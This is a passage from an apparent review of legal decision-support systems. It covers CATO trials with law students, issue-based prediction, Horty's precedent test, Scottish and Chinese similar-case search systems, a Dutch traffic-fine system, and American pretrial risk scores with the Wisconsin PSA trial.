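CATO's developers tested it on students several times, so there is much better evidence about its users than about HYPO's. *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain* (Aleven and Ashley, 1995) describes an early trial with 17 first-semester law students at Pittsburgh. CATO then had 45 cases and tools for searching and comparing them, but did no tutoring of its own.

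Seven students worked in pairs with CATO for two sessions of two hours, guided by Ashley, while Aleven typed their queries. The other ten spent the same time in a class taught by legal methods instructors and searched the Westlaw database. All of them took a written test before and after. Other instructors graded the tests, along with a set of answers that CATO had generated, without knowing that a program had produced any of them. The scores for making arguments, as percentages of the maximum, were:

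| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Students using CATO with a tutor | 52 | 41 |
| Students in the class | 56 | 46 |
| CATO's own answers | 68 | 78 |

The fall in the students' scores is not meaningful, because the second test had different questions and graders. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, though with so few students the trial could easily have missed a real one. CATO's answers scored higher than any student's. Aleven and Ashley took this as a sign that students could learn more from the program, but they also noted that its answers may simply have been better organised, or easier to read because they were printed.

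The session transcripts reveal more than the scores about who did the thinking. In one exercise, the students represented a defendant whom Motorola had accused of taking its secrets. They wanted to cite *Eaton*, a similar case in which the defendant had won. CATO's comparison showed two distinctions that Motorola could use. The information in *Eaton* could be reverse-engineered (F16), and the students' client had bribed employees (F2).

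The students rejected both. They argued that competitors in each case already knew the information, so it hardly mattered that someone could also have reverse-engineered it. They then read the summary of the Motorola dispute and found that the "bribe" consisted of large salaries and bonuses for employees who changed jobs. The students did not accept that this was bribery, because companies often pay well to attract skilled people.

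Another student used CATO to test his own idea. He reasoned that security measures are pointless once a secret is out, so a plaintiff with F6 should always lose if F10 or F20 was also present. He searched for such cases, was surprised to find that plaintiffs had won some of them, and refined his theory. Each transcript contains four to ten instances of students using knowledge that CATO did not have. However, a tutor was there to prompt them, and Aleven and Ashley accept that his skill may explain much of this.

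A larger test took place in a first-year legal writing course, again at Pittsburgh. *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills* (Aleven and Ashley, 1997) reports that some students used CATO over three weeks while others learned in small groups from a very experienced instructor. The CATO students improved significantly on basic skills and did about as well as the others. They did less well at writing a legal memo, which requires organising many points into a complete analysis.

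The program had the same weakness. When instructors graded CATO's own answers without knowing where they came from, the answers were among the best in the class on the skills test but below average on the memo. Aleven, in *An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation*, blames the way CATO divides the work into separate skills and simplifies each one. He concludes that teaching with examples should expose students to the full complexity from the start.

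Desai and Ashley built CATO-Dial, a version of the lesson on distinguishing in which the student plays a lawyer in a courtroom and picks distinctions from a menu. Opposing counsel exploits any mistake, and an assistant whispers hints. Desai and Ashley compared this version with the original CATO, which explains the mistake instead. Of 45 college seniors who had places at law school, only 22 did enough of the work to be counted at the end, 15 using CATO-Dial and 7 using the original.

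The two groups did not differ significantly on the first five questions of the final test. For the sixth, students had to distinguish cases in copyright law, which they had not studied, and the CATO-Dial group averaged 6.4 out of 10 while the other group averaged 2.0. This gap suggests that students learn more when someone argues back. But about two thirds of the CATO-Dial group stayed to the end, compared with less than a third of the other group, so the remaining students may not have been comparable.

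None of these experiments tested whether students would notice bad advice from CATO. The Motorola transcript comes closest, and it is encouraging because the students examined the facts behind the factor and disagreed with how the program used the factor.

### Issue-based prediction

CATO leaves the user to decide which argument is better, while issue-based prediction (IBP) uses the same factors to predict the likely winner. To build IBP, Brüninghaus and Ashley combined CATO's way of comparing cases with a short set of legal rules based on the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law.

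Those rules divide a trade secret claim into five issues: value, secrecy, improper means, use and confidential relationship. The plaintiff has to win on value and secrecy, and also has to prove misappropriation. This means showing either that the defendant used improper means to get the information, or that the defendant breached a confidential relationship by using it.

IBP works through them as follows:

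1. It sorts the factors in the current case by issue. Some factors belong to more than one.
2. It ignores any issue that only weak factors raise. A factor is weak if the side it favours wins less than 20% more often than usual when the factor is present.
3. If all the factors on an issue favour one side, that side wins the issue.
4. If the factors conflict, IBP retrieves past cases with the same combination of factors on that issue. Its hypothesis is that the side that won most of them should win the issue. It then tries to explain away the exceptions, for example by finding that an exception contained a knockout factor that the current case lacks. A knockout factor is one that makes the side it favours at least 80% more likely to win than usual. If no past case has the whole combination, IBP searches again with fewer factors.
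5. It applies the legal rules to the results on each issue and predicts a winner, or gives no prediction if the conflict remains.

Mason's dispute shows how this could work, leaving aside which of his factors are weak. The distillery sold an identical product, which supports the claim that it used his recipe, and it knew the recipe was confidential, which supports a confidential relationship. No factor points the other way on either issue. The factors conflict on secrecy, because Mason took security measures but revealed the recipe in negotiations. *Boeing* has the same two factors and the plaintiff won, so it supports Mason. The factors also conflict on value, because the drink was unique but could be reverse-engineered. *Boeing* has neither of these factors, so IBP would need other cases before it could predict a winner.

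Brüninghaus and Ashley compared IBP with several other methods. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Factors, Issues and Values*, reproduce the results, including these for 186 trade secret cases:

| Method | Right | Wrong | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 170 | 15 | 1 |
| Naive Bayes, a standard statistical method | 161 | 25 | 0 |
| HYPO's way of comparing cases | 127 | 9 | 50 |

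IBP was therefore right in 91% of all cases and HYPO's method in 68%. When HYPO's method gave an answer, though, it was right 93% of the time, slightly more often than IBP. Most of IBP's advantage comes from answering cases where HYPO's method abstains. That is a clear improvement for a lawyer deciding whether to settle. A judge may find the abstention more useful, because it indicates that the precedents, compared in this way, do not favour one side clearly enough.

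The accuracy figures also depend on people having already read the opinions and assigned the factors. Judges tend to stress the facts that support their result, so factors taken from an opinion may contain hints about who won. Prediction would probably be harder before a trial, when the parties still dispute the facts. Brüninghaus and Ashley also developed a program called SMILE to assign factors automatically from written descriptions, but it performed less well than IBP. Language models can now assign factors from such descriptions too.

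Unlike a purely statistical method, IBP gives an explanation with each prediction. A lawyer can see how it decided each issue and read the precedents it relied on. *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes* describes VJAP, a 2017 system that goes further and generates written arguments for its predictions. *Issue-Based Prediction Basics* introduces openlcbr, a public version of IBP. The explanations do not show whether the law required the predicted result or only made it likely.

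### When precedents force an outcome

In a series of papers on that distinction, the philosopher John Horty asked how a precedent limits what a later court may decide. He was responding to the legal theorist Larry Alexander, who argued that later courts must apply the rule a precedent lays down and may not distinguish their cases from it. Horty first defended a different view, that a precedent controls only cases that are at least as strong for the side that won.

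Factors make this view precise. Suppose that the plaintiff won a precedent in which the set of plaintiff's factors was P and the set of defendant's factors was D. In a new case the sets are P′ and D′. The precedent forces a decision for the plaintiff if P′ includes everything in P, and D′ includes nothing outside D:

P ⊆ P′ and D′ ⊆ D

Suppose the plaintiff won an invented precedent in which the defendant agreed not to disclose the information (F4), the plaintiff took security measures (F6), and the plaintiff disclosed it to outsiders (F10). Then P is {F4, F6} and D is {F10}.

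In the first new case, all three factors are present and the defendant also knew that the information was confidential (F21), so P′ is {F4, F6, F21} and D′ is {F10}. The plaintiff has every factor that the earlier plaintiff had, plus F21, and the defendant has no new factors. A court that follows the precedent must therefore decide for the plaintiff.

In the second new case, the plaintiff took security measures and told outsiders, but the defendant never agreed to anything. P′ is {F6} and D′ is {F10}. Because F4 is missing, the defendant can distinguish the precedent, and the court may decide for either side without contradicting the earlier decision. Its choice will then limit later courts.

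Horty's later account allows that the winning side may not have needed all its factors. If the first court said it decided for the plaintiff because of the security measures, its reason was {F6}, and that alone outweighed {F10}. The condition becomes R ⊆ P′ and D′ ⊆ D, where R is the court's reason. On this reading, the second case is no longer open, and the plaintiff must win it too. Lawyers often find it hard to tell from an opinion exactly which factors the court relied on, so they can disagree about whether a case is open even when they agree on which factors are present.

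Precedent leaves most possible cases undecided. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues calculate that 13 factors on each side give 8,192 possible sets for each side and about 67 million ways to pair them. The invented precedent, read narrowly, settles 4,096 of those pairs. Many of the rest will never arise in practice, but 148 cases can cover only a small part of those that might.

IBP can predict an outcome in nearly every case because it divides the problem into issues. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues give a simplified example with five issues and three factors for each side on each issue. This requires only 64 comparisons per issue, or 320 in all, and fewer than 200 cases can cover a large share of them. The division assumes that each issue can be decided separately, so a very strong showing on secrecy, for example, cannot make up for a weak one on value.

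Unlike a prediction, Horty's test shows a judge whether a precedent forces the outcome. If the test shows that one does, she can check the factors and the precedent, and if both are right, she has little choice but to follow it unless she has the power to overrule it. If the test shows that the case is open, she knows that the decision is hers and that she needs reasons beyond the precedents. IBP would print "plaintiff" for both a forced case and an open one, so a busy judge could easily treat an open question as settled. A tool that combined the test with prediction could report "open, but plaintiffs usually win such cases".

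One limit of the test is that it assumes an extra factor always helps the side it favours, which is not true of reasons in general. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues repeat an example about a man who dislikes jogging in the heat or in the rain, but enjoys it when it is both hot and raining. The test also assumes that the precedents do not contradict each other. An arbitrator, who is generally not bound by earlier awards, would learn from it only whether her decision was consistent with them.

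### Who assigns the factors?

All these methods start from a list of factors, and the person who made the list may already have decided much of the case. The Motorola dispute shows how much can depend on it. CATO's factors for the dispute and for *Eaton*, which the defendant won, were:

| | Plaintiff's factors | Defendant's factors |
|---|---|---|
| Motorola dispute | F2, F4, F6 | F5, F10, F17, F20 |
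| *Eaton* | F4, F6 | F5, F16, F17, F20 |

On these lists, *Eaton* does not settle the dispute under Horty's test. Motorola has F2, the bribe, which the plaintiff in *Eaton* lacked, and the defendant lacks F16, reverse engineering. Suppose a judge accepts both of the students' arguments. The bonuses were then not a bribe, so F2 disappears, and reverse engineering added nothing in *Eaton*, so the court's reason there was only F5, F17 and F20. The defendant in the Motorola dispute has all three, and Motorola has no factor that the losing plaintiff in *Eaton* lacked. *Eaton* now requires a decision for the defendant, although only the description of the facts and the case law has changed.

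Bench-Capon and Atkinson generalize the objection. Under the *Restatement*, courts should consider the extent to which outsiders know the information and how easily others could acquire it. Both are matters of degree, but most of the CATO factors drawn from this passage are either present or absent. An analyst who assigns one of these factors therefore decides both how far the feature is present and how much of it is enough. Bench-Capon and Atkinson argue that both questions are for the court to decide, and that dissenting judges often disagree with the majority about only one of them.

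They reply by keeping factors but letting some of them vary by degree. They rebuilt CATO's analysis so that a factor could have any value from 0 to 1, and found that 17 of the 26 factors worked well enough as yes-or-no facts while nine needed a scale. The program compares the values with thresholds that the user can see and change. In one invented dispute, a company kept drawings of its product in an unlocked drawer and a visitor photographed them. The program records the company's security measures as 0.6, because they were rather lax, and its thresholds start at 0.5. A lawyer can argue that 0.6 is too generous or, separately, that a threshold is too low. In CATO she could only argue that the factor was present or absent, or that the court should prefer one set of factors to another.

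This makes the analyst's judgment easier to see, but the analyst still has to make it. Bench-Capon and Atkinson acknowledge that courts do not express security measures as decimals. Judges do say that one case is stronger than another, however, and the numbers can reflect that order. A figure of 0.6 may look more exact than the judgment behind it.

CATO's exercises suggest a simpler safeguard. The students read the facts of the new dispute and chose its factors themselves, and they could read a summary of each precedent before relying on its factors. A lawyer or judge could do the same, then run the comparison with and without any doubtful factor. She would need to reread the part of the file about whether the bonuses were a bribe only if removing F2 changed the result. This check doesn't cover facts that none of the 26 factors describes.

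## Showing judges similar past cases: Scottish sentencing and Chinese similar-case search

Rissland, Ashley and Aleven designed HYPO and CATO for people who argue cases. A judge can also use past cases to check whether the decision she is about to make is in line with other judges' decisions. Two systems have given judges that information without recommending an outcome. In Scotland, judges could choose whether to consult the Sentencing Information System, which fell out of use in the 2000s. In China, the Supreme People's Court requires judges to search for similar cases, and sometimes to explain in the judgment whether they followed one.

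### The Scottish Sentencing Information System

Scotland's High Court of Justiciary tries the country's most serious crimes, and its judges have wide discretion over sentences. In the early 1990s the Lord Justice-Clerk, Scotland's second most senior judge, saw a demonstration of a sentencing database from New South Wales and thought his court might find one useful. Cyrus Tata, Neil Hutton and colleagues at the University of Strathclyde began work on a prototype in 1993.

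The senior judges also had a political reason to want the database. Ministers were proposing sentencing guidelines and mandatory minimum sentences. *Exploring Unwarranted Disparities in Sentencing in Scotland* (Tata, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judges saw the database as a better way to make sentences consistent and thought it might prevent the legislation.

A judge entered features of the offence and the offender, and the system displayed the sentences the court had passed in similar cases, including the highest and lowest, and how often each occurred. She could change the criteria and see the displayed sentences update at once, and for some cases she could read brief remarks by the sentencing judge. The database eventually held about 15,000 cases, covering all the High Court's sentences from 1989 to 2003 and its decisions on appeal.

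Suppose a judge is thinking of giving ten years to a man who robbed a shop with a knife and injured the assistant. She enters the details and finds 60 similar cases, with sentences from three to nine years, most around five or six. (These figures are invented.) She narrows the search to robberies in which someone was hurt, and the typical sentence rises to eight years. The display does not show whether this robbery was worse than those. She can still impose ten years if she thinks that is right, and she does not have to mention the system.

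The hardest part of the design was deciding which cases count as similar. Most sentencing databases start from the legal name of the offence and add aggravating and mitigating factors. In *Representations of Knowledge and Discretionary Decision-Making by Decision-Support Systems*, Tata, Wilson and Hutton (1996) object that a name such as "robbery" reveals little about how serious a crime was. They also argue that factors make sense to a judge only in relation to each other and to the whole case, an objection that applies equally to CATO's lists of factors.

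Their system offered two kinds of search. In one, the judge chose the most serious conviction and added the others as further information. In the other, she described everything the offender had done as a single course of conduct. The researchers included both because judges said they thought about cases in both ways. The two searches could return different cases with a different range of sentences, so the judge's choice of search could affect how unusual her own sentence looked.

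Everyone involved agreed from the start that judges would be free not to use the system and that it would never identify a "correct" sentence. Its designers still expected it to have some influence. Tata, Wilson and Hutton suggest that where there are many past cases, a judge would presumably need good reasons to go above the highest sentence or below the lowest, even though no rule prevented her. They did not test this prediction. Tata, Burns and colleagues later described something similar in the work of professionals who advise sentencers. These advisers usually select apparently neutral information in a way that favours the outcome they prefer.

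### Why the Scottish system lapsed

The university researchers first collected the data from court archives. Court clerks were then supposed to take over and record each new case as it was decided. After the handover, senior managers in the courts service decided not to give the clerks the recommended training or check the quality of their data. The senior clerk thought that clerks were professionals and would know what to do. The clerks gradually stopped feeling obliged to enter new cases, and judges lost interest as the information went out of date.

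By then, the judges who had championed the system had also moved on, the threat of legislation had receded, and no institution was responsible for keeping it going. The University of Strathclyde's *Influence on judicial decision making and increased public understanding of sentencing practice* reports Tata's view that keeping the system closed to the public contributed to its loss of momentum. If defence lawyers and prosecutors had been able to quote its figures in court, judges would have had a reason to look at them.

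Earlier Canadian systems had similar trouble. One ran in four provinces, but by 1990 only Saskatchewan still used it. Its designer, Anthony Doob, concluded that Canadian judges had little interest in what other trial judges were doing and took their guidance from the courts of appeal. Another system, in British Columbia, closed in 1992 after high costs and too little consultation with judges. The New South Wales system has lasted much longer. The state's Judicial Commission, which also trains judges, runs it as part of a larger legal research service.

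Ireland launched a successor to the Scottish system in 2010, with Tata's advice, and opened it to the public. It began with just over 1,000 cases, while Ireland's criminal justice system deals with about 500,000 matters a year. Ireland's justice minister said the new system helped make sentences more uniform, but the University of Strathclyde's account gives only visitor numbers and press coverage as evidence and doesn't compare sentences.

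There seem to be no published figures on how often Scottish judges consulted their system or how often they changed a sentence after doing so. The effect would have been hard to measure, because judges could search in several ways and nobody recorded what sentence a judge had in mind beforehand. Researchers cannot fill the gap with official statistics either. Tata and colleagues found in their 2026 report that Scottish court data do not record the seriousness of offences well enough to compare similar cases. The system's own database was much better suited to measuring consistency, but the courts service had let it go out of date.

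### China's duty to search

Chinese law rests mainly on legislation, and until about 2010 court rules prohibited judges from citing past decisions in their judgments. The Supreme People's Court then began to publish guiding cases, which are decisions it selects and edits for lower courts to follow. It had published 229 by May 2024. In July 2020 the court issued guiding opinions that require judges to search for similar cases of all kinds. Susan Finder explains the opinions article by article on her blog, Supreme People's Court Monitor, in *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020).

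Under the opinions, a similar case is one that resembles the current case in its basic facts, disputed points or legal issues and whose judgment is already in force. The judge must search if:

- she or her colleagues propose to send the case to a meeting of specialist judges or to the court's adjudication committee, which discusses difficult cases;
- the legal principles are unclear or conflict;
- the court president or the head of her division orders a search under their supervisory powers; or
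- another relevant reason arises.

The judge can search by keyword, article of law or related case. She starts with the most authoritative source and may stop once she finds a similar case there. Except for guiding cases, she should give priority to cases from the last three years.

In February 2024 the Supreme People's Court opened the People's Court Case Library, a searchable collection of selected cases. Finder reviews its first ten months in *Update on the People's Court Case Database*. By November 2024 the library contained all the guiding cases and about 4,000 other "reference cases". Its regulations, which have 30 articles, took effect on 8 May 2024, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Issues Guidelines for Chinese Court Case Database* (2024). They make searching the library compulsory. The law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner, in *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working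 Procedures for the Construction and Operation*, says they also require judges to rule in line with similar cases in the library. The regulations do not make library cases a source of law, however, so a judge may use one to support her reasoning but not as the legal basis for her decision.

Together, the 2020 opinions and the 2024 regulations give past cases different weight:

| Type of case | Weight | If a party cites one |
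|---|---|---|
| Guiding cases | Judges must consult and follow them, unless later law conflicts | The judgment must state whether the court followed the case, and why |
| Reference cases in the library | Judges must search for them and take them into account | The judgment's reasoning must respond |
| Other judgments of the Supreme People's Court, the provincial high court, other higher courts or the same court | Judges may consider them | The court may respond in the judgment or in another way, such as orally at a hearing |

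The judge in charge of the case is responsible for the search, but someone else may carry it out. Yuan (2022), in *How "Case Law" Works in the Chinese Courts*, describes doing many of these searches as a student intern in three courts. The results usually went to the judge's assistant, who checked them thoroughly, and then to the judge.

The judge writes a report on the search that covers the database, the search method and how she used the results. The report goes into an internal part of the case file that the parties and their lawyers cannot see. Supreme People's Court Monitor points out that they can therefore check whether the search was accurate only through the court's response to the cases they cite.

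### What Chinese judges do with the cases

The best evidence comes from Lu Xu, a property lawyer at Lancaster University. Xu, in *Rethinking China's Emerging Case Law System*, analysed more than 10,000 judgments, most of them from 2019 to 2021, that mention guiding cases or similar-case searches. After removing mistaken references and merging related judgments, he had 806 cases that involved a guiding case:

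| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The court cited a guiding case on its own initiative | 173 |
| A party cited one and the court followed it | 24 |
| A party cited one and the court declined to follow it | 74 |
| A party cited one and the court did not respond | 524 |
| Other, mostly guiding cases that parties had submitted as evidence | 11 |

Parties cited guiding cases in 622 of these disputes. Courts ignored the citation in 84% of them, although the rules required a response. When courts did respond, they declined to follow the case about three times out of four, usually with a single sentence saying that the facts were different.

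Xu also found 2,883 cases that mention a similar-case search. In about 85% of them, the court did not respond to the party who had raised it. Courts then did not have to answer in the judgment unless the party had cited a guiding case, so this silence does not show that judges failed to search. When a judgment did discuss a search, it almost never identified the cases the judge had found.

Chinese judgments rarely refer to guiding cases. In 2020, the peak year, 2,215 cases referred to a guiding case, about one in every 13,000 that the courts resolved. Studies that look for matching text have found many judgments that use a guiding case without naming it, so judges rely on guiding cases more often than they name them.

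The most cited one, Guiding Case 24, shows how much freedom judges keep. A car hit an elderly pedestrian whose osteoporosis made her injuries worse. The court held that the insurer had to pay in full because her fragile bones were not her fault. Chinese courts have mostly confined the ruling to traffic accidents, and often to compulsory insurance, though a common-law lawyer might read it as a general rule that people who injure someone must take the victim as they find her. One court refused to apply it to a child who had injured someone's eye with a twig. Others have treated osteoporosis as a normal part of ageing, unlike illnesses such as heart disease, and have reduced compensation by as much as 80 or 90%.

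Other guiding cases have made some judges less flexible. In Guiding Case 15, a court held three companies liable for one another's debts because they had mixed their staff, business and finances. Some judges now require all three kinds of mixing before holding companies jointly liable, although the guiding case did not rule out other grounds.

Judges also use the searches to find facts. One looked up the usual daily compensation for a lorry that was out of use, to save the parties the cost of proving it. In a dispute over a married couple's debts, a court relied on what the wife had said about their finances in two earlier cases, and it is unclear whether the creditor knew about those cases. A party who doesn't know what the judge has found cannot challenge or explain it, even when the search tool doesn't recommend a decision.

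Xu's figures describe what judges wrote, so they cannot show whether a search changed a decision. The public database he used is also incomplete, and he stopped collecting data before the case library opened. No published study seems to have tested whether similar disputes were decided more consistently after the 2020 opinions than before.

### Consistency and discretion

The argument for both systems is that two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances should not receive different sentences because they appeared before different judges. A judge who sees only her own cases may not know that she is unusually severe. In Scotland she could find out and decide for herself whether to change. A voluntary system also leaves her free to give an unusual case an unusual sentence. However, the judges who most need the information may be the least likely to look at it.

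China's duty to search applies to those judges too, at least in the kinds of cases it covers. It also gives parties something to hold the court to, and Finder expected it to make litigation more predictable. China Justice Observer's *Why China Establishes Guiding Case System and Similar Case Retrieval System* describes the aim as unifying the application of law and restricting judges' discretion, which goes beyond informing judges. In an exchange on Supreme People's Court Monitor, Yuan says the main motive is arguably administrative consistency within the court system rather than respect for precedent as such.

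Consistency with earlier decisions is valuable only if those decisions were sound. If High Court judges had sentenced some group of offenders too harshly for years, the Scottish display would have made a harsh sentence look normal and a fair one look lenient. In China, the Supreme People's Court chooses the guiding cases and can leave out decisions it thinks wrong, but this selection gives a central body more influence over how judges decide.

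### Does a duty to explain make judges conform?

A tool that only retrieves cases can still put pressure on a judge if departing from them takes more work than following them. Suppose a judge has two hours to finish a judgment, and the search finds a similar case that was decided differently from how she is inclined to decide. If she must justify departing from the case but can follow it without comment, following it is easier. She is still free to depart from it, but one condition of meaningful control is that she can do so without undue burden.

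China's rule for guiding cases is more even-handed as written, because the court has to give reasons whether it follows the case or not. Appeal courts' enforcement also suggests that the duty is mainly to respond when a party cites a guiding case. Xu found no case in which an appeal court explicitly overturned a decision because the lower court had not followed a guiding case. But in a couple of cases, appeal courts ordered a new trial because the lower court had not responded to a party's citation, and others sent cases back because the judge had not searched for similar cases. This enforcement is uneven, and one appeal court called a failure to respond a "minor defect" that did not affect the result.

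The figures from 2019 to 2021 therefore give little support to the idea that having to explain makes judges conform. Most judges did not explain, and those who did usually declined to follow the cited case. But the figures don't show that judges decided freely. Many of the citations may have been weak, since parties cite whatever helps them. The figures would also miss a judge who changed her mind after a search and then wrote her judgment without mentioning the search.

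Pressure may also come from inside the court. A court president can order a search, and the report stays in the internal file. Chinese judges are personally accountable for their decisions under the judicial responsibility system, and Finder expected them to respond to most cited cases orally to reduce their risk. One judge in Xu's sample wrote that a decision of the court directly above his had "weak, latent binding force" on him. That court would hear any appeal from his judgment, though no rule made its decision binding.

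The 2024 regulations may increase the pressure, because judges now have to respond in writing when a party cites any of the thousands of cases in the library. A new study would have to test whether judges respond more often than they did to guiding cases.

Some Chinese courts also use software that compares a judgment with similar cases and gives a warning if the judgment deviates from them. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions on AI in the courts list these warnings among the uses courts should support, as part of judicial management, but prohibit AI from replacing a judge's decision. A related rule for Beijing's prosecutors relies on people to notice possible conflicts with earlier decisions. Guidance from the Beijing Municipal People's Procuratorate, *北京市人民检察院关于加强类案检索和案例援引的工作指引（试行）* (2023), requires a prosecutor to search for similar cases if the decision she plans may conflict with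 earlier decisions of her own office or a higher one.

A deviation warning puts more direct pressure on a judge than a search does, because it singles out her decision as unusual and a supervisor may see it too. The software can measure how far a sentence is from the average, but someone has to read the file to tell whether a large difference means the judge made a mistake or the case was different. There seem to be no reliable published figures on how often these warnings are justified, or how often judges change a correct decision after receiving one.

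## Advice that names an outcome: a Dutch traffic court and American risk scores

A tool that finds similar past cases can also count how they ended and suggest the most common result. HYPO left its users to choose the winner, and the Scottish sentencing system showed a range of sentences without picking one. IBP predicted winners, but its developers tested the predictions on old cases, not with people making decisions. Evidence on how a suggested outcome affects the person who receives it comes from a Dutch court's experiment with traffic fine appeals and from American courts, where judges have used risk scores for more than twenty years.

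### Traffic fine appeals in the Netherlands

For her doctoral research, Manuella van der Put, a senior judge at the District Court of East Brabant, designed and tested a system for minor traffic cases. According to Tilburg University's *Artificial intelligence can help judges improve efficiency and quality* (2022), the system extracted the facts from the file, checked whether the driver had met the deadline and paid the required security, linked the case to similar ones in a database, and suggested the most common outcome among them. The court had not yet put it into use.

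In an invented example, a driver appeals against a speeding fine because a hedge had grown over the sign. The system finds 100 appeals about hidden signs, of which 70 failed, and suggests dismissing this one. That saves the judge a search and shows her how other judges treat such appeals. But the suggestion would be the same if 51 appeals had failed, or 99, so she needs to see the count too. She also needs to know why 30 drivers won. If most of them had sent in a photograph of the sign, and this driver has too, those cases are more relevant than the 70 that failed, but a simple count gives all 100 the same weight.

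Van der Put found that the system could not weigh legislation and case law for itself or classify the facts legally, such as deciding whether a half-covered sign counts as visible. She expected a later version to give reasons taken from earlier cases and draft a judgment from standard blocks of text. She also concluded that computers could already decide some simple cases on their own, though judges remained indispensable overall.

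In *Justitia ex machina*, Kolkman, Bex and colleagues (2024) studied a system for traffic fine appeals at a Dutch court. Van der Put was one of the researchers, and the system was probably hers or a later version of it. The team used action research, helping to develop the system while studying it, and drew on interviews, observations, documents and an experiment with users. They compared the system's decisions with those that legal experts made with and without it, and found that using the system affected the experts' decisions.

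Floris Bex, another member of the team, described the result differently in his inaugural lecture at Utrecht University. Bex (2026) explains in *AI & Recht* that the court's legal staff treated the system's recommendations as support and made the final decision themselves. Both accounts can be true. A person can make the final decision in every case and still decide some of them differently because of a suggestion on her screen. Whether this is an improvement depends on the cases in which she changed her mind. The suggestion might correct someone who had been dismissing appeals that her colleagues would allow, or it might cause the driver with the photograph to lose his appeal.

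Kolkman and colleagues conclude, in line with earlier research, that courts do best to use AI to support legal decisions. They add that the procedure for traffic cases may itself reduce some of the risks. Bex argues more generally that people should stay in charge because judges reason and do not predict. In the hedge case, the 70 failed appeals are good evidence of what another judge would do, but they do not explain why this driver should pay. Kolkman and colleagues evaluated a system they had helped to build, at a single court, so their findings need confirmation elsewhere.

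### American risk scores

A criminal risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence. These scores also draw on past cases, but in a form that no lawyer can cite. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for example, combines nine facts about the defendant, using weights that its designers apparently estimated from old records and rounded to whole numbers. A judge who doubts the result can only look for facts that the nine factors leave out.

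There is often good reason to doubt a score. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who went on to offend had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not. A coin toss would achieve 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, in which the figure ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Even at 0.73, a tool ranks more than a quarter of such pairs the wrong way round.

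The effect of the scores on decisions is hard to measure because courts that adopt them often change other things at the same time. A meta-analysis of 22 studies found 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending with risk tools, but more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias, and its authors rated the evidence as weak. In Virginia, which introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from the tool's advice and that its influence shrank over time. That influence should have grown if judges had been drifting into automation bias.

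### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the PSA's assessment only in even-numbered cases. In every case, the judge decided whether to release the arrested person on a signature or require a small or large cash bail. The trial covered 1,891 cases, enough to detect an effect of reasonable size.

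When the assessment was available, the decision agreed with the PSA's recommendation 70% of the time. Two kinds of error were not significantly more or less common in the cases with an assessment: leniency towards people who went on to offend, and harshness towards people who would not have done so. This result was the same across race and gender.

The 70% figure overstates the PSA's influence, because the judge would have agreed with many recommendations without seeing them. If the two would have agreed in 65 cases out of 100 anyway, for example, the advice may have changed only five decisions. The researchers also found that the PSA's recommendations had a higher error rate than the judge's unaided decisions, largely because the PSA recommended cash bail when it was unnecessary. Yet the judge's decisions did not measurably worsen when the PSA was provided. This is some evidence that the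 judge stayed in control, though nothing in the trial suggests that the PSA helped.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that the design may have hidden an effect. According to them, only one judge took part, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write of "judges", and that judge saw the assessment in about half the cases. To be consistent, a judge in this position might ignore the assessment even when it is there, or might learn its patterns and apply them to the other half. Decisions in the two halves would then look similar, even if using the PSA in every case would change judges' decisions.

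Raji and Liu also model a judge who stops responding after too many high-risk warnings, and one who loses trust after seeing the tool make mistakes. They used mathematical models and simulations based on the trial's data, so they show how the estimate could be wrong but not that it was. A better design would involve many judges and vary the share of cases in which each sees a score.

### Why frequent overrides are not enough

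An override shows that a judge was free to disagree, not that she was right to. Suppose two judges each receive 100 recommendations to release or detain, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and each overrides 30:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 20 | 5 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 10 | 25 |
| Total overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Right decisions | 90 | 60 |

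A judge who followed every recommendation would have made 80 right decisions. Judge A did better than that and Judge B did worse, but a court that recorded only their override rates could not tell the two judges apart.

Real judges seem to differ in a similar way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges who decided on pretrial release, some of whom outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. The judges who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release people whose case reports mentioned aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a very good predictor of misconduct. Both groups considered facts beyond the score, but only the better judges chose relevant ones. With so few judges, the finding is only suggestive.

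Research by Kleinberg and colleagues helps explain the bad overrides. They found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. The judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and jail low-risk people accused of serious ones. Overrides can also be unfair. In Virginia, judges departed from the advice in favour of some groups of defendants, but Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice alone would explain.

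Researchers could do this work because a risk score predicts an event. If the court releases a defendant, it eventually learns whether he returned to court. It never learns what the people it jailed would have done, which is the main difficulty in all these studies. No such event follows when a judge dismisses an appeal about a hidden sign. To find out whether she was right to depart from the suggestion, someone would have to ask a higher court or a panel of experts, and they might disagree with one another.

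### Evaluative AI

If a suggested outcome can draw people towards the wrong answer, a designer could leave it out and supply only the evidence. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) argues for this by describing two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you mention. Miller reports that only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster, although most decision tools work as Bluster does.

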